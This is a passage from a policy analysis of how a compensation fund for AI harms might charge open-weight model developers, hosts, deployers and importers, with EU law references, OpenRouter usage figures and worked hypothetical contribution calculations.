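| What happens | Who is liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| A university publishes a model for research, outside any commercial activity | Nobody |
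| Deployer H builds the university's model into its chatbot | H, but not the university |
| Developer B publishes weights to promote its paid services, and H builds them into its chatbot | H, and possibly B |
| Another company turns B's writing model into a prescribing tool, which B had not foreseen, and sells it | That company, as a manufacturer |
| A foreign manufacturer sells a device containing the model through an EU importer | The manufacturer and the importer |

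If H and B are both liable, the patient can collect the full amount from either, and H can then try to recover a share from B. H loses that right if B was a small company when it supplied the software and H had waived the right by contract.

The AI Act separately exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences in general, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption surprisingly limited. The exemption excludes high-risk systems and many that interact directly with people, so a health chatbot would probably not qualify. Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, adds that components should not be exempt if their supplier makes money from them, for example by selling technical support.

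Open-source developers of general-purpose models get a different concession. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The concession requires a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, so a model can be open-weight without qualifying. Models with systemic risk are also excluded. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

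The exemption from appointing a representative would matter most to a fund, because a foreign developer would have no local contact to receive an invoice. The Commission's guidelines on retraining would leave another gap, because they treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that. The Product Liability Directive's test would suit a fund better, because it depends on whether a modification creates a new hazard or raises the risk.

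Neither law would necessarily stop a country from charging an open-weight developer. The directive's preamble lets member states decide on compensation schemes that fall outside liability law, so they could set their own rules on who pays into a fund.

### Where open-weight models stand

Open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed models to replace them in many products. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that, since January 2026, they have lagged by an average of four months on its combined measure of ability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train their models on the questions in a private test, so the larger figure may be the better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

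China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is closing its gap in AI ability with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. American companies also release open-weight models, including some versions of Meta's Llama.

Nobody can fully count the use of open-weight models, because no one collects usage data from private copies. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models.

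Chinese models processed about 58 per cent of American companies' OpenRouter tokens, three times the share in mid-January, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The share briefly reached 63 per cent in the first week of July. These figures include Chinese models that are not open-weight. They also leave out developers' own services and consumer apps, where closed American models may have a much larger share.

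### How the bill changes when B leaves

Suppose Developer B publishes its model's weights, stops selling access and leaves the hypothetical fund, while claims stay at $300 million. The revenue the fund can charge falls from $30 billion to $20 billion, so the contribution rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If Developer A then loses a quarter of its revenue to B's free model, the chargeable revenue falls to $17.5 billion and the rate rises to 1.71 per cent.

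| Party | B contributes | B leaves | A also loses a quarter of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1% | 1.5% | 1.71% |
| Developer A | $100 million | $150 million | $129 million |
| Developer B | $100 million | none | none |
| Deployer H | $40 million | $60 million | $69 million |
| Deployer C | $60 million | $90 million | $103 million |

H and C end up paying 71 per cent more than at the start, although their sales have not changed. A pays less in the last column than in the one before, but only because it has lost $2.5 billion of business.

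The deployers may still save money overall. If H used to pay B $500 million a year for access and now spends $100 million running the free model, it saves $400 million, while its contribution rises by only $20 million when B leaves the fund. This is a good reason to charge the companies that benefit from a free model when its developer pays nothing.

The fund's charge also does little to drive A's customers away at these rates. An increase from 1 to 1.5 per cent adds at most about 10 cents to a $20 subscription, so customers leave mainly because B's model is free. The charge would matter much more if claims were ten times as large, because the rate would then rise from 10 to 15 per cent and, after A's loss, to about 17 per cent. Each increase would give more customers a reason to leave, which would raise the rate again for those who stayed.

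### Safety and the decision to publish

While B contributes, it pays a third of the bill, so it saves about 33 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. An $8 million test before release that prevented $30 million of harm would cut B's contributions by $10 million. Once B has left, the same test saves it nothing through the fund, though B might still run it to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

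When B leaves, the remaining companies save more from each dollar of prevented harm. A's saving rises from 33 to 50 cents, H's from 13 to 20 cents and C's from 20 to 30 cents. This gives H more reason to add checks or choose a safer model. But A can't repair B's model, and no one can repair the copies that strangers are running.

No sensible company would give up $10 billion of sales to avoid a $100 million contribution, but the exemption could sway a developer that expects to earn about the same whether or not it publishes its weights. Suppose it would make $200 million in profit from $1 billion of sales if it kept its model closed, or $195 million from related products if it gave the model away. A 1 per cent charge on sales would cut the first figure to $190 million, and the developer would publish its weights. Because a release can't be undone, the fund should not reward it unless legislators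 have decided that open release is worth encouraging.

### Leaving out the victims

The fund could protect its contributors by refusing claims that involve the models of non-contributors. If B's model causes $100 million of the harm, the fund's bill falls to $200 million and the rate returns to 1 per cent, so A, H and C pay what they paid before B left. The people harmed by B's model then bear the share that B used to pay.

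Two patients could receive the same wrong dose, and the fund might compensate only one of them because their chatbots ran on different models. Many victims would not know which model was involved, so the fund would have to investigate before paying, and a company might withhold its logs to keep its customers eligible. If H used B's model, it would pay $40 million a year into a fund that would not compensate its patients.

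If open-weight developers stay outside the fund, it could still cover every product from a contributing deployer, whichever model the product uses. It might then exclude only harm from copies of a model that people run privately. The excluded victims would include people defrauded by criminals using such copies, and they would often have nobody else to claim from. If the fund otherwise replaced lawsuits, the law would at least have to let these victims sue.

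### Collecting from hosts and deployers

Many companies that use an open-weight model rent access from a host. Suppose hosts selling access to B's model earn $5 billion a year, and A loses no revenue. The base rises from $20 billion to $25 billion and the rate falls from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent. The hosts pay $60 million, A pays $120 million, H pays $48 million and C pays $72 million.

Hosts are easier to find than the people who download a model, and they have customers and billing records. They can also install corrected versions and refuse to offer a dangerous model. Deployers know the most about the final use, like the exporters in the US nuclear proposal, so charging both hosts and deployers reaches the companies with some control over the product. But a host with a tenth of that $5 billion market would save only 2 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented, and H might move to a foreign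 host if the charge were large.

Revenue also understates how much people use cheap models. Suppose the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine earned 20 cents per million tokens and the American ones earned $3. The Chinese models would have brought in about $22 million in that November week and the American ones about $58 million, although the Chinese models handled nearly six times as many tokens. The fund would have collected most of its money from the models people used less. A charge per medical consultation would correct this for products like H's, but would not suit a host that doesn't know what its customers are doing.

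### Collecting from importers and distributors

The Product Liability Directive makes importers liable alongside foreign manufacturers, and a fund could charge them on the same principle. An importer that sold $2 billion of medical devices containing B's model would raise the base from $20 billion to $22 billion. The rate would fall from 1.5 to 1.36 per cent, and the importer would pay $27 million.

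This works for physical devices because customs records identify the importer and the sale has a price. A downloaded model may have no recorded importer and no price. The 2024 EU design would charge the distributor when a system's provider is abroad, but a repository's free downloads generate no sales to charge. The fund could set a fee per download, but a student who uses the model for an afternoon might then pay the same as a company that uses it to serve a million customers.

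The directive offers a useful way to find the responsible company. If a victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, the distributor has one month to name such a company or its own supplier, or it becomes liable itself. A fund could similarly charge an app store that offered a chatbot and could not say who had supplied it.

### A government share

Governments can fill a gap in the oil funds' contribution base. Every member of the Supplementary Fund must contribute on at least one million tonnes of oil a year, according to the IOPC Funds. If companies in a country received only 400,000 tonnes, the government would pay for the other 600,000, which would have cost £893 at the 2017 rate. Under the 1992 Fund, a government pays its companies' contributions only if it has volunteered to.

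An AI fund could set a minimum contribution base of $25 billion, with the government paying on any shortfall. If B left and the base fell to $20 billion, the government would pay 1.2 per cent of the missing $5 billion, or $60 million. Hosts would pay the same amount under a charge on their revenue. The government would also have a financial reason to find new contributors, because each one would reduce its payment.

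Public money can compensate victims when no company can be made to pay, but it doesn't make B's model safer. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries use compensation schemes for victims who cannot find a liable and solvent company. Under the directive, such schemes should preferably not use public revenue, though its preamble leaves the choice of public or private money to each country.

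### A release fee or a bond

A release fee would charge the developer once, when it published its weights, so the fund would have to estimate the harm in advance. If B's model caused $80 million of harm in the first year and the harm halved every year after that, the total over five years would be $155 million. Later years would add only $5 million. But if harm stayed at $80 million a year for ten years, the total would be $800 million, and a fee of $155 million would cover less than a fifth of it.

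A fund with no claims data could not choose confidently between these estimates. The fee could vary with safety test results, which would reward B for improving the model before release. But after paying it, B would have no further financial reason to publish corrections.

With a bond, B would promise $155 million for five years, and the fund would draw on it only for claims that it traced to B's model. If those claims came to $95 million, B would keep the other $60 million. Until claims used up the bond, B would save a full dollar for each dollar of traceable harm it prevented, compared with 33 cents as an ordinary contributor. It would save nothing by preventing harm that nobody could trace to it. A bank might guarantee the $155 million for 2 per cent a year, or $3.1 million.

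Such a bond could last five years, the liability period in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. For that period, the bill would make a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from models that others derive from the release. It would exempt independent hosts and deployers, the companies that are easiest to charge.

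Either instrument would be hard to impose on a foreign developer. A government could bar domestic hosts from offering a model without a bond, but that could cut local companies off from useful models. Individuals could still download them from abroad. Most universities also couldn't afford the fee. A threshold based on training computation would spare small projects, and the model bill exempts accredited universities.

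### A separate account

The fund could keep a separate account for harm involving open-weight models, as the HNS Convention does for different cargoes. Suppose H uses B's model, C uses A's, and open-weight models cause $150 million of the year's claims. The hosts and H together earn $9 billion, so they each pay 1.67 per cent of their earnings, or $83 million for the hosts and $67 million for H. A pays $94 million and C pays $56 million to cover the other $150 million.

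A and C no longer subsidise the users of a free model. H saves 44 cents for each dollar of open-weight harm it prevents, compared with 16 cents when hosts and deployers share one account. But H also has to help pay for harm caused by criminals who use the same model. If the hosts moved abroad and stopped contributing, H would owe the whole $150 million, or 3.75 per cent of its sales. An account this small would need money from the main fund in a bad year.

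### Two cases that are hard to charge

Two users of B's model show how far each remedy reaches. A hospital group downloads the model and runs it on its own computers to suggest doses, without selling any AI service. A criminal runs a copy at home to clone voices for scams and is never identified.

| Remedy | Hospital group | Anonymous criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on hosts and deployers | Pays nothing if the base is sales; could pay if the law treats it as a deployer | Pays nothing; contributors cover the harm |
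| Charge on importers or distributors | Pays nothing if it downloads the model directly | Pays nothing |
| Government share | Taxpayers help to cover the harm | Taxpayers help to cover the harm |
| Release fee | B pays in advance | B pays in advance |
| Bond | B pays if the hospital's records identify the model | B pays only if investigators can identify the model |
| Separate account | Other users of open-weight models pay | The same users pay, or the main fund if the model is unknown |

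The fund could base the hospital group's contribution on what the group spends on running the model, since there are no sales to charge. The Product Liability Directive counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and a fund could likewise count the hospital group as a deployer. If the group spent $8 million a year on running the model, a rate of 1.2 per cent would bring in $96,000, which the government could collect through an existing tax return.

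The criminal will not pay any charge on use. Of these remedies, only a release fee makes the developer pay for such harm without tracing it, and it works only if B can be made to pay and the estimate was high enough. Otherwise, other contributors or taxpayers must compensate the victim, much as insured motorists pay for hit-and-run accidents.

These cases could matter more as open-weight models improve. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that month of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models. OpenAI competes with those models, but the Firefox result gives his warning some support.

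### The case for exempting open-weight developers

Advocates of open release argue that it serves research. University scientists can examine a model's parameters, modify it and repeat one another's experiments without a company's permission. Orrick notes that the AI Act's preamble similarly describes open-source software as a source of research, innovation and economic growth. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes this recognition but warns developers that the Act's exemptions are "not blank cheques".

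The research argument justifies an exemption for a university or a group of volunteers. It is weaker for a company with billions in other income that gives away a model to increase its sales. Even when a release benefits the public, taxpayers could support it with a grant. An exemption instead makes A, H and C pay for the benefit, and they pay most when the model causes the most harm.

Open models also increase competition. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes very large cost reductions once a permissively licensed open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks. A small deployer that can run a free model depends less on a large developer's prices and contract terms. If a high release fee led developers to keep their weights private, customers could lose more than the fund gained. Kahn's article similarly warns that strict liability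 could curtail open-source development.

This is a good argument against large fees on release, but it hardly applies to a modest charge on hosts. With a charge of 1.2 per cent, a host that sells a million tokens for 20 cents would have to raise its price by about a quarter of a cent. The model would still cost far less than most closed ones. Competition is also a less useful guide to value if one company's customers must pay for a rival's accidents and the rival's customers don't have to.

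Another advantage of open-weight models is that independent researchers can test them for as long as they like and publish faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. A deployer can also keep using the exact version it tested, whereas the developer of a closed model may change it at short notice. Outside testing and stable versions could both reduce claims, and a fund could apply a lower safety factor to a deployer that uses a well-tested version.

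But finding a fault does not correct it in copies that nobody updates, and publishing it can help attackers. People can also use their access to remove safeguards, and CBS News reported in October 2026 that open-weight models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight. A fund could record the model involved in each claim, where that is known, to help determine whether scrutiny prevents more harm than open access causes. Until it has those records, it has little basis for giving every open-weight model a discount or a surcharge.
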